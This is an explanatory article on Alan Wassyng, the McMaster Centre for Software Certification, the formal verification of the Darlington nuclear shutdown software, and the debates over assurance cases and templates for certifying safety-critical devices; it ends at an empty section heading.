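# Alan Wassyng, the McMaster Centre for Software Certification and their influence on how safety-critical software is certified

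## Who is Alan Wassyng, and what did he learn from licensing a nuclear shutdown system?

Alan Wassyng is a software engineer at McMaster University in Hamilton, Ontario. He works on safety-critical software, whose failure can injure or kill people, and on how an outsider can decide that such software is fit to use. His views on that question come largely from his work on the Darlington nuclear station, east of Toronto. Starting in 1989, he helped verify the programs that shut down its reactors when something goes wrong. Darlington's shutdown systems were the first in Canada to be based on software, and the regulator had no experience of judging such a system. Wassyng worked on them until 2002, and in 2009 he co-founded the McMaster Centre for Software Certification (McSCert) to study the question more generally.

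Regulators of pacemakers, cars and aircraft face the same problem. A company brings them a finished product containing code that few people outside the company have read, and they have to decide whether the public may rely on it.

### Certification and the assurance case

Certification is a judgement, usually by a regulator or other independent body, that a system meets accepted criteria. In *Positioning Verification in the Context of Software/System Certification* (Bender, Maibaum and colleagues, 2011), Wassyng and his colleagues add that the criteria should be well defined and measurable. They also warn that a program can satisfy its specification and still be dangerous if the specification is wrong.

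An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has stated properties such as safety or security. A safety case is the older form and covers only safety. For example, the manufacturer of a motorised garage door might claim that the door will not crush anyone standing under it. Two smaller claims would support this main claim, that the sensor detects a person in the doorway and that the door reverses within half a second of a detection. The evidence would be a test report on the sensor for the first and timing measurements for the second. The manufacturer would still have to argue that the two smaller claims together are enough, and a sceptical reader would ask what happens when the sensor fails.

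Engineers often draw such arguments as diagrams, most commonly in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Rectangles hold the claims, parallelograms hold the strategies for splitting claims into smaller ones, and circles at the bottom hold the evidence.

Although nobody at Darlington drew a GSN diagram, Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum's *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (2011) later described the argument made there as having "the substance, if not the form" of a safety case.

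### The dispute over Darlington

Each Darlington reactor has two independent shutdown systems. Shutdown System One drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and Shutdown System Two injects a liquid that absorbs neutrons. Ontario Hydro, the provincial utility, and Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), the state-owned company that designed the reactors, chose to let software decide when to "trip", or shut down, the reactor. They expected this to save about a million Canadian dollars and make later changes easier. In 1982 the regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, told them it had no objection in principle.

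The most detailed outside account of what followed is a case study by Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston (1993), in *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods*. The regulator paid for part of their work, though they drew on interviews with both sides, Wassyng included. By their chronology the trouble built up slowly. A 1985 audit found that the developers were not always following their own plan, and by early 1987 the board's staff could not tell from the documents whether the software did what the requirements asked. In the middle of that year the board hired David Parnas, a computer scientist then at Queen's University. (Wassyng and his co-authors have dated the episode to 1988.)

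Parnas recommended redesigning the code around information hiding, the principle that each decision likely to change should be confined to a single module, so that changing it later doesn't affect the rest of the program. Ontario Hydro and AECL refused. They believed that the code had a good history, that testing had revealed no safety problem, and that a rewrite could introduce new dangers.

To break the deadlock, Parnas proposed in January 1989 that the utility prove mathematically that the existing code matched its requirements. By May the two sides had agreed on a procedure. Bill Kelly, a retired utility engineer who worked on the verification, recalls in the slides for his talk *Parnas Tables* that Hydro agreed "reluctantly", while interest mounted on a station that had cost billions.

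The work had four steps. A team led by AECL rewrote the informal requirements as mathematical tables. Analysts at Ontario Hydro wrote a table for every subprogram in the code, giving its outputs purely in terms of its inputs. Other analysts, independent of those who had tabulated the code, then compared the two sets of tables and investigated every difference. Finally, Ontario Hydro walked the regulator through the results, with an independent consultant as moderator. Writing from the regulator's side in *Assessment of safety-critical software in nuclear power plants*, Parnas, Asmis and Madey describe the aim as a systematic comparison of the program's behaviour with the engineering specification.

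Wassyng joined the project to work on the code, signing on for six weeks but staying nearly ten months. He had trained as an applied mathematician at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg and had run his own consulting firm since 1986. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Alan Wassyng*, a short biography, credits him with leading one of the teams that turned the code into tables. Craigen and his co-authors name Rick Hohendorf of Ontario Hydro as the head of that work, so Wassyng presumably ran a group under Hohendorf.

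### How a tabular expression works

The tables at Darlington were tabular expressions, which are mathematical functions written as tables whose conditions cover every input without overlap. Here is an invented trip function, far simpler than the real ones. Let P be reactor power as a percentage of full power. The trip signal should turn on when P reaches 110, turn off when P falls below 105, and hold its previous state in between so that it does not flicker.

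| Condition | Trip signal |
|---|---|
| P < 105 | off |
| 105 ≤ P < 110 | same as in the previous cycle |
| P ≥ 110 | on |

At 103 the signal is off, at 112 it is on, and at 107 it depends on what came before.

In *Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems*, Lawford and Wassyng (2012) give the two rules that a proper table must obey. Completeness requires that at least one of the table's conditions be true for every possible input, and disjointness requires that no two conditions ever be true together.

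If the author mistakenly writes the last condition as P > 110, no row applies at exactly 110, and the function has no value there. Anyone proving completeness must then show that every P is below 105, at least 105 but below 110, or above 110. The proof fails at P = 110.

Or suppose the last row is right but the middle one reads 105 ≤ P ≤ 110. Then two rows apply at 110. If the signal was off in the previous cycle, one row keeps it off and the other turns it on. The disjointness check would catch this mistake because both conditions can hold at once, at P = 110. Tests at 103, 107 and 112 would have missed both mistakes.

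Comparing the code's table with the requirements table catches a different kind of error. Suppose a programmer writes code that trips only *above* 110 and otherwise holds its state down to 105. Its table is complete and disjoint, but it differs from the requirements at exactly 110, where the signal should be "on" and the code instead keeps the old signal. At Darlington, a difference like this went to the utility's safety division, which had the code changed only where safety was at stake.

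None of this helps if 110 is the wrong number. Nuclear engineers have to judge that, and a major reason for using tables is that these engineers can read them.

### The licence and the bill

The analysts did all of this by hand, using Microsoft Excel to lay out the tables. At the peak, 25 to 30 people were working on it. Kelly remembers 60- to 70-hour weeks for a year, and gives an example of a routine whose 34 executable lines of code became about 21 pages of tables. *On Software Certification* (Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford, 2010) reports more than twenty large binders for the two systems, whereas the 1993 case study reports 25 three-inch binders for each, including specifications and code as well as proofs. Richard Taylor, who reviewed the material for the regulator, ended up redoing many of the proofs himself and asking questions wherever his results differed.

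Shutdown System One had only about 2,500 executable lines of code, according to Craigen and colleagues. The software that controls the reactor from day to day was far larger, at around half a million lines according to Bender and colleagues, but it ran separately and needed a much lower level of assurance. If the designers had combined control and shutdown in one program, complete verification would have been infeasible.

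The board allowed low-power operation in November 1989 and full power in February 1990. Its letter of 23 February called the software "acceptable for the present" but unsuitable in the longer term, and told Ontario Hydro to redesign it once the parties had defined a proper standard. Until then the utility could not change the shutdown software, because the regulator saw no way to judge a change without repeating the entire verification. The redesign that Parnas had wanted instead of the proofs would now follow them.

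The participants still disagreed afterwards about whether the proofs had made the reactors safer. Parnas told the case study's interviewers that the review had found a major error, since corrected, which earlier tests and reviews had missed. Dominic Chan, who led the work on the requirements at AECL, valued the precise requirements but thought the proofs did little except convince the regulator. Kelly is harsher, saying that upwards of $30 million was spent "with no increase in safety" on a process that ignored the compiler, the timing and the kernel (the small core program that runs the others). Craigen and colleagues concluded that the exercise was costly but had succeeded, because it exposed discrepancies and led to changes in the code in a few instances where safety was an issue. Their findings count against Kelly's claim of no increase in safety, but they hardly settle whether the money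 was well spent.

The cost is also uncertain. The case study puts the shutdown computers at about $16 million Canadian, a quarter of it for verification, and the labour at 35 person-years. Kelly gives $18 million for the verification alone, based on a rough calculation that seems to assume sixty people working sixty hours a week for a year at $100 an hour. At the same hours and rate, 35 person-years would cost about $11 million, so the two accounts differ on the number of people as well as the price. Delay probably cost more than either figure. Craigen and colleagues estimate a delay of at least two to three months, at $20 million a month in interest, although Parnas pointed out that vibration and faulty bearings were also holding up the station.

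### Doing it again in the right order

Lawford and Wassyng complain that people cite this first project whenever they want to dismiss tabular methods. They argue that any formal method would have struggled with code written without proofs in mind. The redesign, which took up much of the 1990s, was the chance to test that claim.

Ontario Hydro (later Ontario Power Generation) and AECL began by writing a joint engineering standard. Its first principle is that developers must document the required behaviour as mathematical functions, in a notation with well-defined syntax and semantics. The new process split verification into two steps, checking the design against the requirements and the code against the design, so that nobody again had to check code directly against requirements. Developers listed the changes they expected in future and confined each to one module. They proved results for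 ranges of constants rather than single values, so that an engineer could later adjust a setting within its range without a new proof. Each subprogram had to read all its inputs, then compute, then write its outputs. Otherwise, a timer might change value during a calculation, which could make a proof impossible.

For the design, the thing to prove was an equation:

REQ = OUT ∘ SOF ∘ IN

REQ is the required behaviour, from the physical quantities the system monitors to the ones it controls. On the right, reading from right to left, IN is what the sensors and input hardware do to a measurement, SOF is the software, and OUT is the output hardware. In Lawford and Wassyng's example of the input side, coolant at 500.3 kelvin produces 3.4 volts at a sensor, a converter turns the voltage into the number 2785, and a small software module turns 2785 back into 500 kelvin. The rest of the program works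 in kelvin, so if the station replaces the sensor, only that module has to change.

The redesigned Shutdown System One had 84 inputs, 27 outputs and 40,000 lines of code, including comments. Custom tools extracted the tables from the project's word-processor documents and passed them to PVS, a proof assistant from the research institute SRI that helps construct proofs and checks them. PVS verified roughly 70% of more than 200 blocks in the designs of the two systems. People wrote the arguments for the rest by hand, mostly where timing was involved. After any change, the team could rerun the proofs overnight and see which ones failed. The team also repeated all the tool-based work by hand, because regulators give little credit to an unqualified tool if a single mistake in it could let an error through.

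Wassyng and colleagues write that the second licensing went "remarkably smoothly", largely because the utility had asked the regulator to comment in advance on its planned deliverables. The regulator still wanted to understand the development process, but its main task was to assess an agreed set of documents. It did this by audit, picking a slice through the system once the work was complete and having the developers walk it through that slice. The developers could not predict which slice it would pick, so they had to get everything right.

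These are participants judging their own project. Wassyng was a senior member of the redesign team, and Mark Lawford worked on it as a verification consultant. Some support comes from a talk by two officials of the board's successor, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission. Lojk and Zeng (2010), *Regulatory perspectives on software for nuclear applications*, lists among the lessons of Darlington that regulators should take part from an early stage and that the existing standards were not sufficient. But other things had changed besides early agreement. The station already had its licence, so no finished plant stood idle while inspectors read tables, and Wassyng and colleagues themselves note that the regulator had few licensees then and could give this one plenty of time.

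Most of the lessons Wassyng and his colleagues draw are about when to do things. Developers should build quality in from the start, because checking afterwards can't add it, and should write down the reasons for each decision as they make it. The regulator and the company should agree beforehand on what will count as acceptable. Even a regulator that has confidence in the people and the process should still examine the product itself. Wassyng and his colleagues later broadened this last point into a criticism of how most software is certified.

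### From Ontario Hydro to McMaster

In *Lessons Learned from a Successful Implementation of Formal Methods*, Wassyng and Lawford (2003) count thirteen years of work on the Darlington systems. Both men were academics by the end of that period. Lawford had joined McMaster's Department of Computing and Software in 1998, according to McMaster University, and the earliest course listed on Wassyng's McMaster page dates from 2000–2001. In 2009 they founded the McMaster Centre for Software Certification (McSCert) with Tom Maibaum, a colleague in the same department, and Wassyng became its first director. The centre describes its mandate as developing methods and tools for dependable software, passing them on to industry, and training graduate students.

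Wassyng is now on the centre's management team, without a stated academic title. The centre's undated staff page lists Lawford as acting director, but the entry for Richard Paige, a specialist in model-based engineering, still lists him as the current director. Lawford is most likely standing in for Paige or has taken over from him.

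## What do Wassyng and his colleagues think certification should rest on?

At Darlington the regulator ended up examining the shutdown software itself. In the 2000s most software regulators mainly checked how a company had developed its program, and Wassyng and his colleagues wanted them to examine the program instead. In a first short statement of this view, *A Product-Focused Approach to Software Certification* (February 2008), Maibaum and Wassyng argued that self-regulation of critical products does not work and that outside bodies have to certify them.

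### The baby walker and the pacemaker

At a workshop the same year, Wassyng and colleagues made the case at greater length, starting with the example of a baby walker, a wheeled frame that lets infants move around before they can walk. They imagined a regulator who treats the walker the way regulators treat software, by evaluating the manufacturer's development process, looking over a list of materials, and reading the test plan and results.

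In practice, regulators test the baby walker itself. An American standard measures the force needed to tip a walker that has run into an obstruction, and the turning force needed when a child leans over. It later added tests on moving walkers, because a stationary test can't show whether a baby will go down a flight of stairs. Wassyng and his colleagues find it strange that a baby walker has to pass tests designed for baby walkers while a pacemaker has to satisfy a generic standard for software development. They complain that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates pacemakers, described good development processes in its guidance but gave no objective criteria for judging the result.

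They admit that product tests also have limits. Canada banned baby walkers, since even a well-built walker may be a bad idea. They still think the product standard helped, because it let officials rule out poor manufacturing as the cause of the injuries.

Their main argument is that a good development process proves little about whether a particular program is safe. In an invented example, 95 of every 100 programs developed under a certain process turn out to be safe. A regulator who checks only the process learns something about the hundred programs as a group, but can't tell whether the one up for approval is among the five unsafe ones. Wassyng and his colleagues compare relying on the process to trying someone for murder on circumstantial evidence alone.

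Evidence about the product is uncertain too, since tests cover only some inputs and a proof depends on the specification being correct. But a failed test reveals a fault in the program itself, whereas an audit of the process can find no problems whether or not the program has that fault.

Regulators settled on process mostly because it is easier to check. Software engineers have no agreed measures of dependability, and testing can't replace them, because programs don't behave continuously. An engineer who has loaded a beam with one tonne and then with three can be fairly sure that it will hold two, but a program may work at 109 and 111 and fail at 110. The lack of measures is also the weak point in the group's position, since they want certification to consist of measuring the product but concede that nobody has yet found adequate things to measure.

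They also keep a role for an "idealized" process. The idea comes from Parnas and Paul Clements, who advised software designers to "fake" a rational design process. The regulator and the industry agree on the documents an orderly project would produce, such as requirements, a design, review reports and test reports. A company may work in a different order and make false starts, as long as it delivers those documents in the end. The regulator then judges the documents and the program, and disregards how well the company ran the project.

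The group has wavered over how much else about the process should count. In their slides *The Recent Trend to Assurance Cases*, Maibaum, Wassyng and colleagues (2010) wrote that process should be "irrelevant" when certifying software. A year later Bender and colleagues took what they called the middle ground. They sort evidence by its distance from the product. Immediate evidence is the product itself, including its code and requirements. Direct evidence, such as test results and proofs, describes the product. Indirect evidence, such as the developers' qualifications and methods, describes the circumstances in which the product was made. They want direct evidence to count most, but would keep using indirect evidence until there are good measures of software. This position is easier to defend than the one in the slides, because a regulator who ignored indirect evidence today would often have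 too little evidence to make a decision.

### The case against safety cases

By 2010 safety cases seemed to offer the product focus the group wanted. Bloomfield and Bishop (2010), in *Safety and Assurance Cases*, sum up the appeal in the slogan "What has been achieved not how hard you have tried". Both work at Adelard, a London firm that sells software for writing safety cases. In its slides, the McMaster group quotes the slogan with approval, then objects to nearly everything else about how people were using safety cases.

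One objection is that if each company argues in its own way, a regulator who has read a hundred cases still doesn't know what to expect in the next one and has little chance of learning where the mistakes usually are.

Another draws on Walter Vincenti, a historian of aeronautical engineering. Vincenti called work "normal design" when engineers know from the outset how a device operates and what features it usually has, and "radical design" when some of that knowledge is missing, perhaps because the technology is untried. Maibaum and colleagues complain that software engineers have avoided building a culture of normal design, and that safety cases encourage them to keep avoiding it. A company that is free to argue for its product's safety however it likes has little reason to settle on a standard way of building an infusion pump.

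They also ask how a regulator should decide whether to accept a finished case, and find very few tools for this in the research on safety cases. The decision is harder for medical devices in the United States, which must be effective as well as safe. A painkiller pump that stops at the slightest sign of a problem will rarely give anyone an overdose, but it will also relieve little pain.

The group wanted prescriptive rules, which say in detail what engineers must do. Bloomfield and Bishop had argued against such rules, drawing on two British inquiries, the Robens report of 1972 on safety at work and the Cullen report of 1990 on the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster. If a company only has to carry out the actions on a list, they write, then safety becomes the responsibility of whoever wrote the list. Such rules are also based on past experience, so they may be useless or even dangerous in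 an industry that is changing quickly, and may eventually stop companies from adopting better methods. Bloomfield and Bishop add that prescription can obstruct open markets and raise costs.

The McMaster group replied with an example from civil engineering. The Canadian standard for concrete buildings tells engineers which section of a footing to analyse and how to compute the forces on it. For thin concrete shells, it lists the simplifying assumptions engineers may make and sets a minimum concrete strength of 20 megapascals after 28 days, which an inspector can check by crushing a sample. The rules are conservative, partly because engineers vary in ability, and committees revise them often. Maibaum and colleagues grant that the point about responsibility has some merit, but say the issue hasn't caused real trouble in other branches of engineering.

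The reply works better for concrete than for software, because the strength requirement rests on theory that experiments have confirmed, while most software standards, according to the same slides, rest on anecdote. Until someone finds a software equivalent of crushing strength, a prescriptive code could specify little except process, which is what the group objected to.

Building rules are also becoming less prescriptive. Spinardi's *Fire Safety Regulation* describes a shift towards performance-based design, which lets engineers depart from the detailed rules if they can show that their building will be safe enough. This counts against the McMaster analogy. But Spinardi also worries that regulators know less than the engineers they oversee and may be unable to check their work. The McMaster group had a similar fear about software.

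The 2006 crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, gives the group stronger support. An independent review found the aircraft's safety case worthless, as *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* reports. The paper accepts that a case written for one system can give stronger assurance than a general standard, and at lower cost. But it adds that a standard comes with a community of people with shared skills, which a one-off safety case may lack. Tim Kelly, who developed GSN at the University of York, thinks it sensible to use both. In *Software Certification*, Kelly (2014) criticises people who rely on standards alone and people who write assurance cases while ignoring the experience that standards contain.

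### From infusion pumps to templates

The McMaster group's way of combining the two grew out of a problem with infusion pumps, which deliver fluids such as painkillers or insulin into a patient at a controlled rate. From 2005 through 2009, the FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving these pumps, and manufacturers conducted 87 recalls. The agency drafted new guidance in April 2010 and issued the final version in December 2014. The final version recommends that manufacturers of new or modified pumps include a safety assurance case when they apply for approval, according to the Federal Register notice (2014).

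In response, Wassyng, Singh and colleagues went further in *Can Product Specific Assurance Case Templates be Used as Medical Device Standards?* (2015). They proposed that manufacturers, academics and regulators together write an assurance case template, a nearly complete assurance case for a class of products, before anyone designs the next product in that class. The template would serve as the standard for the class and replace the existing process standards. They see the pump failures as proof that process standards do not guarantee good products. The failures do show that, but they don't show how many more there would have been without the standards.

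The proposal was a change from 2010, when the group had said that templates might help regulators build expertise, "but probably not enough". The 2015 template gives every case the same shape, but it also states what evidence a company must produce and how good that evidence has to be, which brings it much closer to the concrete code. The group credits part of the idea to John Knight of the University of Virginia, who in 2008 had outlined an assurance case as an alternative to the aviation software standard DO-178B. Bloomfield and Bishop had also called for argument templates for particular industries.

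The FDA did not go that far. Its *Safety Assurance Case* (2014) treats assurance cases as specific to each device, so every newly developed pump would have its own.

### The missing step

A GSN diagram shows how someone has split a claim into smaller claims, and a strategy box explains the split. Neither shows that the larger claim must be true if the smaller ones are. Wassyng and his colleagues call this omission the most important problem with many current assurance cases.

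The garage door from the previous section shows what can go wrong. Its two smaller claims were that the sensor detects a person and that the door reverses within half a second. If the door comes down at 20 centimetres a second, it will drop up to 10 centimetres more before it reverses, so it is harmless only if the sensor reacts while the door is still more than 10 centimetres above the person's head. Neither claim includes that distance. An engineer who writes out the reasoning is more likely to notice the gap than one who only draws the boxes.

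Wassyng (2015), in *A Template for an Assurance Case Shall Be Known as an Assurance*, makes the point with the ancient proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Written as a typical strategy box, the entire proof would be "Argue over the product of known primes + 1". This names the right trick but omits the proof. The new number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any known prime, so its prime factors are not on the list and no finite list can be complete.

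The 2015 paper adds a new box to GSN for this step, marked R for "reasoning". The strategy explains, from the top down, why the claim is split this way, while the reasoning shows, from the bottom up, that the smaller claims together establish the larger one. The reasoning can be long, so a reader may hide it when it isn't needed. According to the paper, early work on GSN recognised the need for such an argument, and the fault lies with current practice rather than the notation.

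They cannot name the industrial cases they have in mind, because companies keep them confidential. But Bloomfield and Bishop, who are on the other side of the dispute and had access to many real cases, support this complaint when they write that "argumentation is seldom explicit". Researchers at Adelard were already working on a remedy. They found that engineers split claims in only a few ways, and for each way they worked out an extra condition that makes the split valid. For instance, someone who divides a time limit among several components has to show that the total time is the sum of the components' times.

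The McMaster group does not say what form the reasoning should take. Some researchers want formal logic, while others follow the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose arguments lead to probable conclusions instead of certain ones. It is also unclear whether an argument can be checked one split at a time, since safety depends on how the whole system behaves. The top reasoning box in the group's diagram states only what the argument would have to show, which the group attributes to a lack of space.

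### Deciding in advance what counts

The template also sets acceptance criteria, which are the conditions an item of evidence must meet before it counts as supporting a claim. If the evidence that a pump's software behaves as its documents require is a test report, the criteria might include how much of the code the tests must exercise and how many failures may remain when the pump goes on sale. Without such criteria, a company that has finished its product will be tempted to decide that whatever evidence it has is good enough.

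The template is partly an answer to Nancy Leveson, a prominent critic of safety cases. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists two of her concerns: confirmation bias, which is looking for evidence that supports a conclusion already reached, and writing the safety case after development is over. Writing a template beforehand deals directly with the late writing, but it only reduces confirmation bias, because manufacturers would help write the criteria and could press for easy ones.

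The 2015 paper gives the example of infusion pumps whose software suffered buffer overflows, errors in which a program writes data beyond the memory set aside for it. Some patients died as a result. Commercial static analysis tools, which examine code without running it, can easily detect such errors, and the FDA now recommends using them. In this example, the claim is that the software is free from common runtime errors, and the evidence is an analysis that found no unresolved anomalies. A manufacturer may add other protection, such as a programming language that rules out many of these errors. The example shows how a regulator can specify what it wants without dictating how to build the pump. The claim and evidence also need their own reasoning box, because a clean result proves the claim only if the tool catches every error of the relevant kinds.

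### A top level without hazards

Most safety cases begin with a list of hazards and argue that the designers have dealt with each. Chapman (2015), in *The Role of Evidence in the Review of Infusion Pumps*, quotes an FDA definition that also centres on hazards. The McMaster template starts instead from the claim that the device does what it was designed to do, with tolerable risk, in its intended surroundings. In the 2015 paper's version, this claim (G1) splits into four:

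- **G2:** The requirements are correct, and cover safety, security and the needs of the people who operate the device.
- **G3:** The device adequately meets its requirements, and building it has added no hazards that remain unaddressed.
- **G4:** The device can cope with changes that one can reasonably expect, and maintenance over its lifetime will not make it less safe, secure or reliable.
- **G5:** The device stays safe when its hardware malfunctions.

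Wassyng, Joannou and colleagues word the last two claims differently in a later book chapter, *New Standards for Trustworthy Cyber-Physical Systems*. There, G4 covers only maintenance, and G5 is the claim that people will operate the system within its defined operational assumptions. They also write that these four claims should not need to change from product to product, although they had just reworded two of them.

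Hazards still matter, but they come lower down, under G2 and G3. One reason for placing them there is that nobody can prove a list of hazards complete. Another is that removing one hazard may create others, so the list keeps changing during development. Wassyng and his colleagues also worry about devices that are safe on paper but don't do their job. They have heard of staff removing a protective cone from radiation machines because they could not otherwise treat obese patients. Finally, hazards differ between products, and the group wants such details near the bottom of the assurance case so that the top can stay the same from one product to the next. They borrow this idea from Parnas's information hiding, though they admit they have found nothing as effective for assurance cases.

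### Filling in a template for an insulin pump

To design a template, the authors imagine writing full cases for two similar products and comparing them. Where both make the same claim, only the evidence differs. Where one product has a feature that the other lacks, the template needs an optional branch. Their insulin-pump example has three kinds:

| Feature | Branches to use | Why it affects the argument |
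|---|---|---|
| Built-in light for reading the screen | none or one | helps the user in the dark but drains the battery |
| Connector for the tubing that carries insulin | exactly one | each type has different advantages and risks |
| Entry of glucose readings, by hand or directly from a meter | at least one | a direct link probably brings more security risks |

If the template allows two connectors, these choices already produce 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 cases. The factor of 3 is for entry by hand, entry from the meter, and both.

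A pump might have a light, a standard Luer connector (a fitting common to many medical devices) and both ways of entering glucose readings. For each feature, the template already contains the claims, the reasoning that connects them to the claims above, a description of the evidence and the acceptance criteria. For the light, it might require a battery test with the light in regular use and set the minimum number of hours the battery must last. The maker chooses the branches, fills in the details of its pump, runs the test and explains why the result meets the criterion. A maker that invents a new connector has to add a branch and record the departure from the template, as companies already do when they depart from a standard.

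A template covers the whole safety case, whereas the safety case patterns that Kelly and others had developed at York are reusable pieces of argument that a company can fit into its own case.

### The limits the group admits

A template makes it easy to fill in the blanks without thinking. This is a serious problem for the group, because they accuse existing standards of encouraging the same thing. They try to prevent it by wording the claims and criteria so that developers have to explain why their evidence is sufficient, but a developer in a hurry can copy an explanation too.

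Any template will also leave things out, and the group has no method yet for finding the gaps when a product doesn't fit. Existing standards may contain useful material that has no place in an assurance case. Even if every item of evidence meets its criteria, there is no accepted way to work out how much confidence to place in the main claim. The 2010 complaint that nobody could judge a case repeatably is therefore only partly answered.

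Wassyng and his colleagues regard systems built from existing systems as a much harder problem, and say that their current idea of a template does not work for such systems.

The proposal also assumes that the products in a class are similar enough to share one argument. Wassyng and his colleagues write that they have no proof of this yet, only preliminary results for infusion pumps and some early ideas about cars. When the 2015 paper appeared, one of its co-authors, Mischa Geven, was still developing the template for insulin pumps as part of a master's thesis.

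## What has McSCert done with companies, regulators, workshops and students?

McSCert started with a grant from the province of Ontario. McMaster University's *Researchers leading projects worth more than $31M* puts the grant at $6,924,691, which the federal government and industry partners were to match, for a total of almost $21 million. (The $31M in the title includes a separate project on plant genes.) The $21 million was the expected cost of the whole project, in which nineteen researchers from three universities would work with eight industry partners. They planned to begin with pacemakers, health monitors, nuclear reactors, banking and financial reporting. The university announced these sums at the outset, so they don't show what the partners eventually paid.

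The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's biography of Wassyng lists the centre's partners, including Ontario Power Generation, AECL, General Motors (GM), Toyota's InfoTechnology Center, Stellantis and IBM. Much of the public record of what these partners received comes from McSCert's own undated "success stories" page, which mentions no failures.

### Proofs for a nuclear plant

The project most similar to the Darlington work was for a power plant that was refurbishing its shutdown systems. The new systems used programmable logic controllers, industrial computers that engineers program by connecting function blocks such as timers and comparators. Linna Pang, a PhD student, worked with the plant and the consulting firm Systemware Innovation. She developed theorem-proving techniques and tools to show that the engineers' block designs correctly implemented the requirements.

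McSCert reports that Pang's tools met the regulator's requirements and that Systemware Innovation used them to verify the new shutdown systems. McSCert also says the tools took much less time than the earlier manual methods, but gives no figures. The centre trained staff working on the refurbishment, and Systemware Innovation hired Pang after she graduated.

A large power company asked the centre how to keep software maintainable and certifiable for 25 years or more. The researchers responded with a process that generates the specification, design, test cases and code from a single store of knowledge. This keeps them consistent with one another after a change, though McSCert concedes that they may all reflect the same misunderstanding.

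Wassyng has also looked at nuclear safety arguments from the assessor's side, with three researchers at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology. In *Safety Argumentation for a Nuclear Reactor Protection System*, Gao, Karpati and colleagues complain that few detailed and widely accepted assurance cases are public, and that those few usually give the developers' view.

### Two arguments for one ultrasound machine

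Arrayus, a Canadian company, makes a machine that performs surgery without incisions by focusing ultrasound inside the body. One machine may treat several conditions, so a single argument that it is safe and effective could become very complicated.

McSCert's researchers started with a hazard analysis, using System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from Nancy Leveson, the critic of safety cases. They then divided the argument in two. A technological assurance case is an argument that the machine's output is right, leaving aside what the output does to a patient. A clinical assurance case builds on this with an argument that one particular treatment is safe and effective. For instance, the technological case might show that the machine heats only the chosen point, and a clinical case might show that heating that point destroys a certain kind of tumour. For three treatments, Arrayus would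 need one technological case and three clinical ones, instead of three complete arguments about the machine.

The centre delivered an assurance case for the Arrayus system. McSCert says the project helped the company "move closer to Health Canada certification", so the system evidently did not have that certification yet.

### Advising the regulators

Wassyng consulted for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 2009 and in 2013–2014, according to his McMaster page. In 2010 the NRC also chose him as one of ten researchers for an "expert clinic" on why judging reactor software depends so heavily on expert opinion. A government laboratory interviewed more than 30 specialists in seven countries to select the ten, who then met for two days.

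The NRC's *Research Information Letter 1001* gives their findings. Neither testing nor auditing the process can provide adequate assurance on its own. Reviewers need several kinds of evidence, joined by arguments to the claims they support. Some people call this structure an assurance case, according to the letter. If the evidence cannot show that the remaining uncertainties are harmless, the plant should have separate protection that does not depend on complex software.

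These findings are closer to the middle position Wassyng and his colleagues took in 2011 than to their dismissal of process in 2010. The letter's summary gives the group's conclusions, so it doesn't show what Wassyng himself contributed.

His work with the FDA is less well documented. The NRC's biography says he collaborated with the agency on the safety of digital systems, and his own page lists it as a research partner, but neither describes a result. McSCert says it has advised both agencies, the US standards institute NIST and the Canadian nuclear regulator, and that it recommended assurance case templates, which the FDA's infusion pump guidance did not adopt. FDA staff also worked regularly with Wassyng in the Software Certification Consortium.

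### The Software Certification Consortium

The Software Certification Consortium (SCC) is a North American group of researchers, companies and regulators that holds workshops on certification. *Potential Collaboration between the Software Certification Consortium and the High Confidence Software* (Wassyng, 2011) traces the SCC's origins to 2004, when the McMaster group tried to start a certification initiative and "could not get people to take it seriously". The group had more success in August 2007, when academics, company engineers and regulators met in Arlington, Virginia, to agree on objectives.

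Fifteen people attended the second meeting, in Minneapolis that December. The organisers asked everyone to complete the sentence "Software certification is hard because . . .", and the group then discussed the answers and voted. Hatcliff, Heimdahl and colleagues (2009), in *A Software Certification Consortium and its Top 9 Hurdles*, give the four that received the most votes, in order:

1. Companies don't know what to produce for the regulator, and the consultants they pay to tell them are often wrong.
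2. Nobody has clearly defined what counts as evidence or how to evaluate it.
3. Developers document the requirements, and their assumptions about the system's surroundings, poorly.
4. Engineers don't fully understand when to use inspection, testing or mathematical analysis.

The group did not rank the other five. Two concern coverage, meaning how much of a program's behaviour the checks have examined. There is no way to add up the coverage from different techniques, and existing measures don't adequately account for timing or for programs that do several things at once. The other three are the difficulty of estimating costs in advance, tools that don't work together, and "laws, regulation, lawyers and politics".

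The top two hurdles closely match what Wassyng had learned at Darlington about agreeing with the regulator in advance. Three of the fifteen voters were McMaster professors, so the list isn't independent support for their views, but it shows that people from other institutions were willing to put those problems first.

Hatcliff and colleagues also list five objectives for the Software Certification Consortium, including promoting the "cost-effective deployment of product-focused" certification standards and bringing formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software) into certification. Neither of these appears in the charter the consortium drew up later, in August 2010, which has four objectives. The charter replaces product-focused standards with "consensus standards", which the consortium would help improve by passing knowledge to existing standards bodies. It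 also calls for revising existing standards instead of rewriting them wholesale. The consortium's website still gives the same four objectives.

Wassyng's slides from January 2011 still list product-focused standards first among the consortium's "major thrusts", and slides from 2013 still list formal methods as a basic theme.

The consortium has little money of its own. As of 2011, McMaster paid for many of its activities, members covered their own travel, and the consortium funded no research. Its steering committee, which Wassyng has chaired from the start, then included Rick Chapman and Paul Jones of the FDA. At the eighth meeting, in November 2011, Jones spoke about assurance cases and Sushil Birla of the NRC presented planned research on safety demonstrations, according to the programme (Software Certification Consortium, 2011). Engineers from GM and NASA also spoke.

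Wassyng once hoped the Software Certification Consortium would meet three times a year, but it has met at most once a year since 2017. It lists 24 meetings in all, with none between May 2019 and May 2023. The 2024 and 2025 meetings, both in Annapolis, Maryland, were about operating safety-critical systems remotely. The most recent was in Rockville, Maryland, on 14–15 May 2026. In 2011 Wassyng thought the consortium's main success was making open, informal discussion of certification possible, a modest claim that fits its record of meetings.

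### What became of the pacemaker challenge

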